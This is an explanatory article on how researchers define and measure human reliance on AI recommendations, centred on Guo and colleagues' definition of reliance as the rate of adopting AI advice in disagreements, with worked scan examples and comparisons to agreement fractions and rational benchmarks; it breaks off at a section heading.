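# Reliance on AI Recommendations Defined as the Probability of Adopting Them in Disagreement

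## What does it mean to rely on an AI recommendation?

Reliance on an AI recommendation is the degree to which a person who makes the final decision adopts the answer an AI system proposes. The term is used in research on AI-advised decision making, in which the system makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to follow it. Doctors use such systems to predict which patients will return to hospital, and judges use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Institutions tend to choose this arrangement when full automation would be risky, illegal or unethical.

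Researchers have measured reliance in several conflicting ways. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability that a person adopts the AI's answer, given that it differs from the answer the person would have given alone.

### The three parts of an advised decision

In one Italian study, 12 radiologists classified 120 knee lesions on MRI scans. Each radiologist first gave a diagnosis without help, then saw one from a simulated AI system and entered a final diagnosis. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reanalysed this study's records together with six other clinical datasets collected in the same way.

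The procedure yields three answers for every case. The unaided judgement is the answer the person gives, or would give, before seeing the AI's answer. The AI recommendation is the answer the system proposes. The final decision is the answer the person submits after seeing the recommendation. In the knee study, the unaided judgements were right 76% of the time, the recommendations 80% and the final decisions 77%.

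Guo and colleagues base their definition of reliance on the person's unaided judgement, which usually goes unrecorded outside experiments. A doctor who sees the system's diagnosis from the start may never form her own. Guo and colleagues call this judgement the "human recommendation" because they treat the person as both a recommender with a view of the case and a decision-maker who chooses between that view and the AI's. This assumes that the person can make their own prediction and that they consult the AI's recommendation before deciding. Someone who copies the system's answer without looking at the scan breaks the first assumption, and someone who never reads the system's answer breaks the second. A researcher could still score their final decisions, but neither person has weighed one answer against another, so it is hard to say what reliance would mean for them.

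### Reliance is not trust

Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. In the standard definition, which John Lee and Katrina See gave in 2004, trust in automation is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but they use questionnaires to measure trust.

Researchers have often used "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), compared two experiments that both set out to measure trust. In the first, Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and measured trust as the percentage of reviews on which a worker followed the machine's prediction.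 In the second, a different team studied an algorithm for university admissions and measured trust with a survey scale. Lai and Tan found that explanations raised trust, and the other team found that they did not. These results may not conflict, because the first concerns behaviour and the second concerns opinion.

People's opinion of a recommendation does not always match whether they follow it. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for invented patients, sometimes with a recommendation and sometimes without. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose in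 line with the recommendation 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Yet the more familiar clinicians tended to rate the recommendations as more useful. Usefulness is not the same as trust, but predicting the clinicians' behaviour from these ratings alone would have given the wrong result.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust guides people's intention to rely on a system, but whether they do so also depends on their time, their workload and the risks they want to avoid. A doctor at the end of a long shift may accept advice from a system she distrusts. Researchers therefore cannot infer how much people trust a system from how often they adopt its advice, or use trust scores to predict what people will do.

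### Complementary performance

People usually pair a person with an AI in the hope that the two will do better together than either would alone. Researchers call this complementary performance, or synergy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, use decision theory to justify this aim. They argue that a rational developer would deploy a human-AI team only if the team adds something to the decision. If the AI would score higher alone, the person is making the result worse.

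In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use the term "human augmentation" for a human-AI combination that outperforms the person alone, a weaker achievement than outperforming both the person and the AI. Augmentation is a sensible target where law, ethics or safety requires a human decision-maker, because the AI can't be used alone. In other settings, they argue, most people who discuss the potential of human-AI systems assume that the combination should outperform both, since otherwise one would use the better of the two.

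Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from a single line of experiments that show both outcomes. The tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy (73%). On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is complementary performance. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so the advice helped them considerably, but they would have scored 73% if they had accepted all of it.

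The second outcome is more typical. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the person and the AI together outperformed the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations and fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern in experiments with generative AI, with a gain of 0.53 over the person alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the two. Their new analysis covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. It has far less evidence for the shortfall than for the gain, because fewer than one in ten of its 1,955 effect sizes come with a test of the AI alone.

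The average in the earlier analysis combines two opposite results. Human-AI combinations outperformed both members when the person was the stronger of the two (by 0.46) but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (by 0.54). In more than 95% of those systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to take its advice. If this hypothesis is right, it would explain why so much research on complementary performance has turned into research on reliance. When a person makes the final decision, the AI can improve the result only through the advice that the person takes.

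Complementary performance is still distinct from reliance because it compares scores rather than describing choices. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team can even settle on an answer that neither member proposed, such as the average of two numerical estimates.

### The conventional definition and its contradiction

If the aim is for a person and an AI together to outperform both the person and the AI alone, the ideal seems to be accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is the conventional definition of appropriate reliance. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting right advice counts as under-reliance. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*, already used these two categories of error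 in a small study of primary-care clinicians diagnosing balance disorders, though they called the second one "self-reliance". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found the convention in 10 of the 22 experimental papers they reviewed, often without an explicit definition. The convention is also easy to apply, because a researcher needs only the advice, the final decision and the correct answer, not a record of what the person would have answered alone.

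Guo and colleagues object that the convention leads to contradictions. When a team scores above the person alone but below the AI alone, the person would have done better by accepting every recommendation, and so seems to have relied on the AI too little. But Guo and colleagues observe that researchers who sort the errors by the convention trace most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying too much. They cite the studies by Bussone, Jacobs, Lai and their co-authors as examples.

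The antidepressant experiment has the clearest numbers. Experts had rated each drug for each patient, which gave each choice a score between 0 and 1. The simulated system recommended the best drug in two cases out of three and a poor one in the rest, for a score of 0.667. The clinicians scored 0.357 alone and 0.356 with the recommendations. Correct recommendations raised their score to 0.384, which was not a statistically significant change, and incorrect ones lowered it to 0.299. Jacobs and colleagues concluded that explanations are not enough to address "overreliance on imperfect ML algorithms". But the clinicians would have scored 0.311 higher if they had accepted every recommendation.

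The two verdicts come from different comparisons. If we compare the clinicians' score with AI advice to their unaided score, the harm came from wrong advice, which cancelled the small gain from right advice. If we compare it to the score of the AI alone, wrong advice cannot have lowered it, because the AI alone would have given the same wrong answers. The whole gap comes from good recommendations that the clinicians did not follow. Guo and colleagues' description of accepted errors as the main source of loss therefore fits this experiment only under the first comparison. That makes the experiment a weaker illustration but does not undermine their complaint, since the convention does not specify which comparison a researcher should make.

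The two readings sometimes agree. In the knee study, both indicate that the radiologists relied on the AI too little. The radiologists performed worse than the AI, and under the convention, more of their final decisions were wrong despite right advice (249) than were wrong in line with wrong advice (103).

### An example with 100 scans

The contradiction appears in an invented example small enough to check by hand. A person and an AI system classify the same 100 scans as diseased or healthy. For each scan, the person makes an unaided judgement, sees the AI recommendation and then makes a final decision. When the recommendation matches the unaided judgement, the person keeps that answer.

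| Unaided judgement | AI recommendation | Scans | Person adopts the AI's differing answer | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | no difference to settle | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | no difference to settle | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 19 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **15** | **78** |

The person alone is right on 60 + 11 = 71 scans and the AI alone on 60 + 19 = 79. Together they are right on 78, which is augmentation without complementary performance. Following the advice corrects 11 of the person's errors and introduces 4 new ones, a net gain of 7 scans over working alone. Accepting every recommendation would get one more scan right, because the person rejects 7 recommendations that are wrong and 8 that are right.

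Although that one scan suggests too little reliance, over-reliance is the more common error under the convention. Of the 22 wrong final decisions, 14 match wrong advice (10 scans on which both were wrong and 4 on which the person gave up a right answer) and 8 reject right advice.

However, the person would have misread ten of the fourteen scans even without the AI. Leaving those ten out reverses the count, to 4 against 8. Guo and colleagues' definition excludes them because it measures reliance only on the 30 scans where the person and the AI gave different answers.

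## How is reliance defined, and why only over disagreements?

On 15 of the 30 disputed scans in the example, the person's final decision is the AI's answer, which makes the person's reliance level 15/30, or 0.5. Guo and colleagues give the general rule as their Definition 1:

γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H)

The symbol y_H stands for the unaided judgement, y_AI for the AI recommendation and a for the final decision. Pr means "the probability that", and the vertical bar means "given that", which restricts the probability to cases that meet the condition to its right. The reliance level, γ (gamma), runs from 0 for someone who never adopts an AI recommendation that differs from their own judgement to 1 for someone who always does.

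The formula in Definition 1 does not include the correct answer. Over-reliance and under-reliance therefore describe a rate that is too high or too low, whereas under the conventional definition they can describe a single final decision. We need a standard to compare 0.5 with before we can call it either one. We also can't tell from the rate whether the person followed the AI on the right 15 scans, so two people with a reliance level of 0.5 could end up with very different scores.

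The definition also treats the final decision as a choice between two answers. On the scans, which are either diseased or healthy, rejecting the AI's answer means keeping one's own. On a question with four options, a person who disagrees with the AI might switch to a third answer. The formula counts that as not adopting the advice, the same as if the person had kept their original answer. Guo and colleagues exclude such cases by analysing a simplified task in which the decision-maker can only pick one of the two recommendations.

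### What the two assumptions contribute

The formula needs both assumptions that Guo and colleagues make. If the person could not form an unaided judgement, y_H would have no value, so nobody could tell which cases were disagreements. If the person did not consult the AI's recommendation, they would not be adopting it even if their final decision matched it.

The formula's result doesn't show when the second assumption fails. Suppose a person never looks at the AI's answers but, on reflection, changes their own answer on 3 of the 30 disputed scans. The only other answer available each time is the AI's, so the person's reliance level is 0.1. Someone who studies all 30 recommendations and rejects every one scores 0, and so appears to rely on the AI less than the person who ignored it.

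Experimenters therefore try to make people think and read. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, locked the submit button for 30 seconds on every task page. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked participants to pick out the features highlighted in the AI's explanation, which they could do only by reading it.

### Earlier forms of the rate

Researchers were computing this rate years before Guo and colleagues defined it formally. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 online workers to predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates. For each date, workers read about the two people, predicted whether one wanted to meet the other again, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their own. The researchers told some workers that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or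 95% accurate and told others nothing about its accuracy, but everyone saw the same predictions.

Yin and colleagues used two measures of how often workers followed the model. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the model's prediction. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the worker changes to the model's answer. In the example with the scans, the agreement fraction is 85/100 and the switch fraction is 15/30. Yin and colleagues presented both as measures of trust, although both record behaviour. Workers who believed the model was highly accurate followed it more often by both measures. The effect shrank once they learned the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 dates.

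A year later, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used nearly the same two measures, the agreement percentage and the "switch percentage." They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice trials, each worker completed 40 trials, first making a prediction and then choosing between it and the model's. If the two predictions matched, the software entered the shared answer automatically. Zhang and colleagues called the switch percentage a "stricter measure of trust" than the agreement percentage because it counts only trials in which a worker deliberately gives up their own answer for the model's.

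Half of these workers had to decide whether to hand the case over without seeing the model's prediction. They couldn't know when they disagreed with the model, so their switch percentage was the share of all trials that they handed over. Only the switch percentage for the other half corresponds to γ.

In the experiment, workers used the model more selectively when they could see how confident it was. They switched to its answer more often overall, and the increase came from cases in which it was more than 80% confident. But their final answers were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the model found the same cases hard. When the model was confident, people had usually reached the same answer already, so there were few disagreements in which greater reliance could help.

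In their study of 249 people answering logic questions, he and colleagues wrote the switch fraction as the number of decisions in which the user switched to agree with the system, divided by the number of decisions with an initial disagreement. On a set of recorded answers, this formula gives the same figure as Definition 1.

"Switching" requires a recorded first answer, which the person then changes. Definition 1 refers to the answer the person would have given alone, so in principle it also covers people who see the AI's answer from the start, provided that researchers can estimate what they would otherwise have said. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) follows Guo and colleagues in computing acceptance rates only over disagreements. For datasets with no first answers, it estimates those answers from a control group that worked without AI.

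Guo and colleagues treat recommending and deciding as separate roles, so the definition also works when two different people fill them. For example, a senior radiologist could receive one reading from a junior colleague and another from an AI system. In that case, γ would be how often the senior radiologist sided with the AI when the two readings differed.

The most useful addition is that Definition 1 applies to any decision-maker, including an imaginary one who makes the best possible use of the available information. Researchers can calculate that ideal decision-maker's reliance level and compare it with a real person's. The switch fraction alone offered no such standard, so He and colleagues, for example, had to use other measures to judge whether their participants' reliance was appropriate.

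### When the two answers match

When a person and the AI both classify a scan as diseased, the final decision is "diseased" whether the person adopts the AI's answer or keeps their own, and it has the same chance of being right. A researcher who sees only the person's initial answer, the AI's answer and the final decision cannot tell which the person did. Guo and colleagues conclude that the reliance level cannot be defined for such a case.

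von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, make a slightly weaker claim. They say that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer and the advice match, because the person may have relied on the AI or may simply have agreed with it. This leaves open the possibility that some people do rely on the AI in these cases and that their decisions just don't show it.

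There is some evidence that reliance, in the sense of a feeling of dependence, can exist without disagreement. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, asked 112 online workers to predict salaries with a model's help and to rate, after every trial, how much they had relied on it. In 29% of the trials in which worker and model agreed, the rating was below 3 on a seven-point scale, meaning that the workers felt they had reached the answer largely by themselves. In the other 71% it was 3 or higher, so many workers felt that they had leaned on the model at least somewhat. Guo and colleagues use the word "reliance" more narrowly, to mean adopting one answer in place of another.

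To include the matching cases, a researcher has to decide how to count them. Counting all 70 matching scans in the example as adoptions gives (70 + 15)/100, or 0.85, while counting them as rejections gives 15/100, or 0.15. The person's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either figure. Leaving the matching scans out gives 15/30, or 0.5, which is the share of disagreements in which the person adopted the AI's recommendation.

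The agreement fraction and some other measures still in use count every match as an adoption. *Beyond AI advice* does the opposite when everyone in the control group already agrees with the AI about a case. It sets the acceptance rate for that case to zero and includes the zero in the average. Under Definition 1, such a case has no acceptance rate, and the zeros make people look less receptive to advice than they were. The size of this effect depends on how many cases were unanimous.

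### What the agreement fraction mixes together

The relation between the two measures is easy to derive. Every final decision belongs either to a case in which the unaided judgement matched the AI's answer or to one in which it did not. Adding up the final decisions that match the AI's answer in each group gives:

Agreement fraction = Pr(agree) × Pr(keep the answer | agree) + Pr(disagree) × γ

In the example, the person and the AI initially agree on 70% of scans, and the person always keeps their answer when the AI agrees with it. The agreement fraction is therefore 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85. A person who ignored the AI would have a γ of 0 but would still score 0.70. With this much initial agreement, the agreement fraction can only vary between 0.70 and 1, and it changes by only 30% as much as γ does.

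The agreement fraction can rank people in the wrong order. Suppose one person's own answers match a system's 90% of the time, and the person adopts the system's answer in 20% of disagreements. Their agreement fraction is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.92. Another person's answers match their system's 70% of the time, and this person adopts the system's answer in 70% of disagreements. Their agreement fraction is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.91. The second person is much more likely to adopt the system's answer in a disagreement, but has the lower agreement fraction.

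The two measures diverge in real data from Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. In its first part, 260 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site each made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted a second date. They gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Each system was right on 35 of the 50 cases. Because several systems can disagree with each other, Tsuchiya and Baba treated the answer most of them gave as "the AI's answer".

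| Task | Agreement fraction, one AI | Agreement fraction, five AIs | Switch fraction, one AI | Switch fraction, five AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Reoffending | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Dating | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Tsuchiya and Baba do not say what their switch fraction is a fraction of, but the figures make sense only as shares of disagreements. If people had switched on 54% of all income cases and ended up agreeing with the AI on 86%, their first answers could have matched the AI's on no more than 32%. That is too low, given that people and the AI were each right about two-thirds of the time.

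In the reoffending task, people's final answers agreed with five AIs significantly more often than with one. The switch fraction also rose, but not significantly. Tsuchiya and Baba concluded that the extra AIs had not increased reliance, because the agreement fraction shows only whether the final answer matches the majority's, and none of their other measures had risen significantly.

The formula above largely supports them. If people kept their answer whenever the AI shared it, their first answers must have matched the single AI's about 70% of the time and the five-AI majority's about 75% of the time. (These rates are approximate because the published figures are averages over people.) If initial agreement had stayed at 70%, the rise in switching would have added only 0.02 of the 0.05 increase in the agreement fraction. Most of the increase came from people and AIs agreeing more often before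 any advice appeared. But the switch fraction did rise by 0.07, and because each group had fewer than 30 people and their switch fractions varied widely, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase of that size.

The table also shows that the agreement fraction shrinks differences in how often people switch. With one AI, people switched in 54% of disagreements about income but only 33% of those about reoffending, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to the higher stakes of a judicial decision. The agreement fractions for the same two groups are 0.86 and 0.80. Because only about 30% of cases were disagreements, a gap of 21 percentage points in switching became a gap of 6 points in agreement.

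Sometimes both measures rise because people are more willing to adopt the advice. When all three AIs in a panel gave the same answer about income, people switched to it in 84% of disagreements, compared with 44% when one AI dissented. The agreement fraction also rose, from 0.73 to 0.97.

### Errors that the person and the AI share

Because the definition leaves out agreements, it misses the errors that the person and the AI share. In the example, there are ten of these, almost half of all the wrong final decisions. A critic could argue that the AI does some of its worst damage in these cases, because a matching answer reassures the person and they stop looking for a mistake.

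People seem to take agreement as reassurance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people scrutinized an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. In the experiment that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes, an AI system combined separate outputs from different kinds of data into one recommendation. The recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not the outputs agreed, but participants followed it more often when the outputs agreed. They treated agreement as a sign of correctness when it wasn't one. This agreement was within the AI system, not between the system and the person, so the result bears on shared errors only indirectly.

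Agreeing with an AI can also change how a person treats its later advice. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) had 301 online workers judge 20 speed dates that people tend to feel confident about. Depending on their group, workers saw a model whose predictions matched the most common human answer on 40%, 70% or all of these dates, but its accuracy was always 70%. All the workers then saw the same predictions for ten more dates that people tend to find hard. Those who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer significantly more often than those who had seen the least. The trend was the same whether the model was right or wrong.

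In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 workers how accurate the model had been on the first 20 dates. Workers' earlier agreement with the model then no longer made a significant difference to their reliance on it. Lu and Yin warn that without such feedback, people may rely too much on models that share their biases.

Definition 1 captures this effect. Agreement on the early dates changed what workers did when they later disagreed with the model, and γ measures that behavior. The definition does not cover a more immediate harm, in which agreement prevents someone from correcting a mistake in the case at hand.

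Suppose that without the AI, the person would have rechecked the ten shared errors and corrected four of them. They would then have got 75 scans right alone instead of 71, and the AI's contribution would shrink from 7 scans to 3. A study that records the person's first impression as the unaided judgement would still report a γ of 0.5. A study that records the final answer the person would have submitted alone would count those four scans as disagreements that ended with the AI's answer, and γ would be 19/34, or 0.56.

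Part of the remedy is to change how researchers obtain the unaided judgement. Yin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues asked for it moments before showing the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment in which participants work through the whole set of cases alone before they see any advice, which gives them more chance to catch their own mistakes. Adding agreements back into the rate would not help, because it would count the 60 scans that both parties got right along with the 10 that both got wrong, and the result would be the same whether or not the person had stopped checking. Agreement may also make the person more confident, but that changes their belief and not their decision.

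### Fewer cases to analyse

Discarding agreements also leaves less data. Papantonis and Belle's participants each completed 16 trials under one of four conditions, which differed in how much information about the model they received. When the researchers kept only the trials that began with a disagreement, their tests no longer detected significant differences. The switching percentages were 50%, 37%, 45% and 34%, which they could report only descriptively. If people and model disagreed about as often as in the example, each participant supplied roughly five usable trials. Someone who never disagrees with the AI supplies none, so their reliance is undefined.

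The switch fraction, which counts only disagreements, can be the more sensitive measure despite its smaller sample. Yin and colleagues applied both measures to the same workers. Before the workers had seen how well the model performed, its stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in their switch fractions and 3.6% of the variation in their agreement fractions. Afterwards, the figures were 1.4% and 0.7%, and five pairs of groups still differed significantly in their switch fractions, while none did in their agreement fractions.

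Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with far fewer people. Their second experiment compared three groups of nine. One group saw only the model's prediction, one also saw a confidence score, and one saw the prediction with an explanation. The groups differed significantly in how often they switched (p = 0.028) but not in how often they agreed with the model (p = 0.537).

The formula for the agreement fraction suggests why. The fraction varies with how often people initially happen to agree with the AI, which has nothing to do with the advice, while the effect of the advice is multiplied by the share of disagreements. Dropping the agreements removes much of this noise, but it also removes data. Whether this helps depends on how many disagreements remain, and Papantonis and Belle evidently had too few.

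Researchers can get more disagreements by running longer experiments or by choosing harder cases. Zhang and colleagues chose harder cases by drawing equal numbers from five levels of model confidence, so uncertain predictions appeared more often than they would in a random sample. This lowered the model's accuracy from 84% on ordinary test data to 75% in the experiment. It also changed the kinds of disagreement that people faced, which is a separate problem.

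### Disagreements are not a random sample of cases

The cases on which a person and an AI disagree tend to be harder than typical ones, and they change whenever the person or the AI changes. This makes γ difficult to compare across systems.

Suppose a person adopts a differing answer 70% of the time when unsure of their own and 20% of the time when sure. One AI system disagrees with them on 30 scans, 18 of which they are unsure about. They adopt its answer on about 15 scans (12.6 + 2.4), so γ is 0.5. A second system also disagrees with them on 30 scans, but they are unsure about only 6. They adopt its answer on about 9 scans (4.2 + 4.8), so γ is 0.3. The person's habits are the same in both cases, but γ is lower for the second system because they were unsure about fewer of the scans on which it disagreed with them.

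Real switching rates vary at least this much between kinds of case. Papantonis and Belle told some participants that the model was right 91% of the time when it predicted a salary below $100,000 but only 59% of the time when it predicted a higher one. When these participants were unsure and the model was confident, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if it predicted the lower salary and 41% of the time if it predicted the higher. These figures come from few trials, but γ would probably have been lower for the same people if the model had predicted high salaries more often.

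The agreement fraction does not solve the problem, because it depends on the same mixture of disagreements and also on how often the person and the AI agree.

A careful experiment can limit this problem. Yin and colleagues randomly assigned workers to groups and showed every group in their main experiment the same dates and the same predictions. Each worker's first answers still determined which dates counted as disagreements, but with about 200 workers per group, these differences should largely even out. They later ran two smaller experiments with different sets of dates and chose not to compare reliance between the two experiments. Someone comparing a hospital's old diagnostic system with its new one has no such control, and should at least report how often doctors disagreed with each system and on what kinds of case.

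Even a perfectly measured difference in γ would not show who used the advice better. When an expert disagrees with an AI system, the system is often wrong, whereas when a novice disagrees, the novice is more often wrong. A reliance level of 0.5 could therefore be too high for the expert and too low for the novice. Guo and colleagues account for this by comparing a person's reliance level with the level that would have earned the highest expected payoff on the same cases.

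## What rate of adoption is the right one?

Guo and colleagues judge whether a reliance level is too high or too low by comparing it with that of an ideal decision-maker. This method comes from research on charts. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) imagined someone using a temperature forecast to decide whether to salt a parking lot. They calculated what an ideal decision-maker would score without the forecast and with it, and used the two scores as the ends of a scale for measuring real people's performance.

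### A choice between two recommendations

Guo and colleagues apply this method to AI advice using their simplified task, in which the decision-maker can only pick the unaided judgement or the AI recommendation. When the two differ on a scan, this is the same as choosing between "diseased" and "healthy". But when both are wrong, as they are on ten scans in the example, even an ideal decision-maker limited to these two options cannot correct the error.

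The ideal decision-maker chooses using the signal, which is everything they can see about a case, in this case the scan and both recommendations. If the system derived an explanation from the scan and its own answer, the explanation doesn't help the ideal decision-maker, who has already taken everything useful from those two. A real person might still learn something from it.

Each final decision earns a payoff that depends on the correct answer. For now, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing. For every signal, the ideal decision-maker knows how likely each recommendation is to be right and picks the one with the higher expected payoff.

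Suppose that 20 of the 30 disputed scans are clear and 10 are blurred. The AI is right on 16 of the clear scans and the person on the other 4. On the blurred scans, the AI is right on 3 and the person on 7. Nothing else about a disputed scan helps to predict which answer is right. That leaves four simple rules:

| Rule for disputed scans | AI answers adopted | Right on clear scans | Right on blurred scans | Right out of all 100 |
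|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the person | 0 | 4 | 7 | 71 |
| Always follow the AI | 30 | 16 | 3 | 79 |
| Follow the AI on blurred scans only | 10 | 4 | 3 | 67 |
| Follow the AI on clear scans only | 20 | 16 | 7 | 83 |

The last column includes the 60 scans that both got right. The rational baseline, R_0, is the expected payoff of always following the AI or always following the unaided judgement, whichever is higher. Here it is 79. The rational benchmark, R, is the highest expected payoff attainable by choosing case by case, which is 83. Guo and colleagues call the difference the value of rational complementation, Δ, and here it is 4. In symbols, with y for the correct answer, S for the payoff, v for the signal and E for an expected value:

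R_0 = max{ E[S(y_H, y)], E[S(y_AI, y)] }

R = E[ max{ E[S(y_H, y) | v], E[S(y_AI, y) | v] } ]

Δ = R − R_0

R_0 and R both take the larger of two expected payoffs, R_0 once for the whole set of cases and R separately for each signal. Δ cannot be negative, because someone who sees the signal can always disregard it and follow the better recommender every time. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the same reason why information in general cannot have negative value for someone who uses it optimally.

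The appropriate reliance level, γ^r, is the reliance level of the ideal decision-maker. The best rule adopts the AI's answer on 20 of the 30 disputed scans, so γ^r is 20/30, or 0.67. A person over-relies on the AI if their γ is above γ^r and under-relies if it is below. The person in the example has a γ of 0.5, so they under-rely on the AI, and their score of 78 is one point below the baseline.

The right rate depends on what the decision-maker can see. If they received only the two answers and not the scan, they could not tell which scans were blurred. The AI is right on 19 of the 30 disputed scans, so their best strategy would be to follow it every time. R would drop to 79, and γ^r would rise from 0.67 to 1.

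### Judging by outcome or by strategy

Following the AI on all twenty clear scans means accepting wrong advice four times, which is over-reliance under the conventional definition. But the ideal decision-maker makes no mistake by doing so, because nothing distinguishes those four scans from the sixteen on which the AI is right. Rejecting the AI's answer on all twenty would avoid four errors and cause sixteen.

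The real person in the example accepts wrong advice four times, the same as the ideal decision-maker. The five-point gap between their scores comes entirely from right advice, which the person rejects on eight scans and the ideal decision-maker on three.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) named the two ways of judging such decisions. Outcome-graded reliance, the conventional standard, depends on whether the advice proves right. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice when they should expect the AI to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. Guo and colleagues present their definition as a precise version of the strategy-graded standard, although γ^r is a rate over many cases and Fok and Weld's standard applies to each decision.

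Fok and Weld object that outcome grading can give opposite verdicts on identical decisions. In their example, two loan applications contain the same information, and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay. One repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, the bank should have accepted the AI's advice in the first case but not in the second, although no one could have told the cases apart. They also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on the rare occasion when it is wrong, this is inappropriate under outcome grading.

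Another of Fok and Weld's examples is less convincing. Avery can classify 80% of a set of images correctly and Blake 50%. An AI classifies only 10% correctly, but its explanations let both people see exactly when it is right. They accept its answer in those cases and otherwise use their own, so Avery scores 82% and Blake 55%. Fok and Weld point out that both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance despite very different scores. But both also follow the best possible strategy, so strategy grading would not separate them either. The example instead supports measuring performance as well as reliance, which Fok and Weld also recommend.

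Outcome grading is still useful, because a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient when the doctor had good reason to follow the AI. If the decision-maker in the example could tell which answer was right on every disputed scan, they would score 90 instead of 83. The seven-scan difference shows how much they could gain from better information, such as a second image. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, sets the ideal rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance at zero. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Zero is a reasonable target if people can check each answer, but no one could reach it in the scan example.

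The two standards agree when people can check the advice. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that says a maze has a way out and highlights the path. Anyone who traces a valid path to the exit knows that the AI is right, so what they should expect is also what turns out to be true.

Strategy grading, unlike outcome grading, also requires deciding what information the expectation should rest on. Fok and Weld list several possibilities. A person who knows only how accurate each party has been in the past should always defer to the better one, which can never produce complementary performance. A person who also looks at the case in hand can do better. For example, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to err there. The AI's answer can also be informative. If a system rarely gives false positives, a person can accept its positive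 answers and scrutinise only the negative ones. Guo and colleagues base the expectation on the whole signal, whereas past accuracy alone would give R_0.

Strategy grading is the better standard for judging whether a person used advice well, because the grade does not depend on what they could not have known. Outcome grading is better for counting the harm that wrong decisions caused.

### When the rate makes little difference

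The gap between γ and γ^r does not measure how much the person lost. Guo and colleagues consider the extreme case in which neither recommendation carries any information about the correct answer. Every reliance level from 0 to 1 then has the same expected payoff, so no single rate is right, and calling someone over-reliant would be misleading.

Near-ties cause almost the same problem. Suppose the AI is right in 51% of disagreements, the person is right in the other 49%, and nothing in the signal helps tell these cases apart. The ideal decision-maker always follows the AI, so γ^r is 1. Someone who never follows it has a γ of 0, the largest possible gap from the ideal rate, but gets only two fewer answers right per 100 disagreements. If the AI were right in 99% of disagreements, the gap would be the same, but the person would get 98 fewer right. For this reason, Guo and colleagues measure how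 much payoff a person loses by following the AI at the wrong rate.

### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

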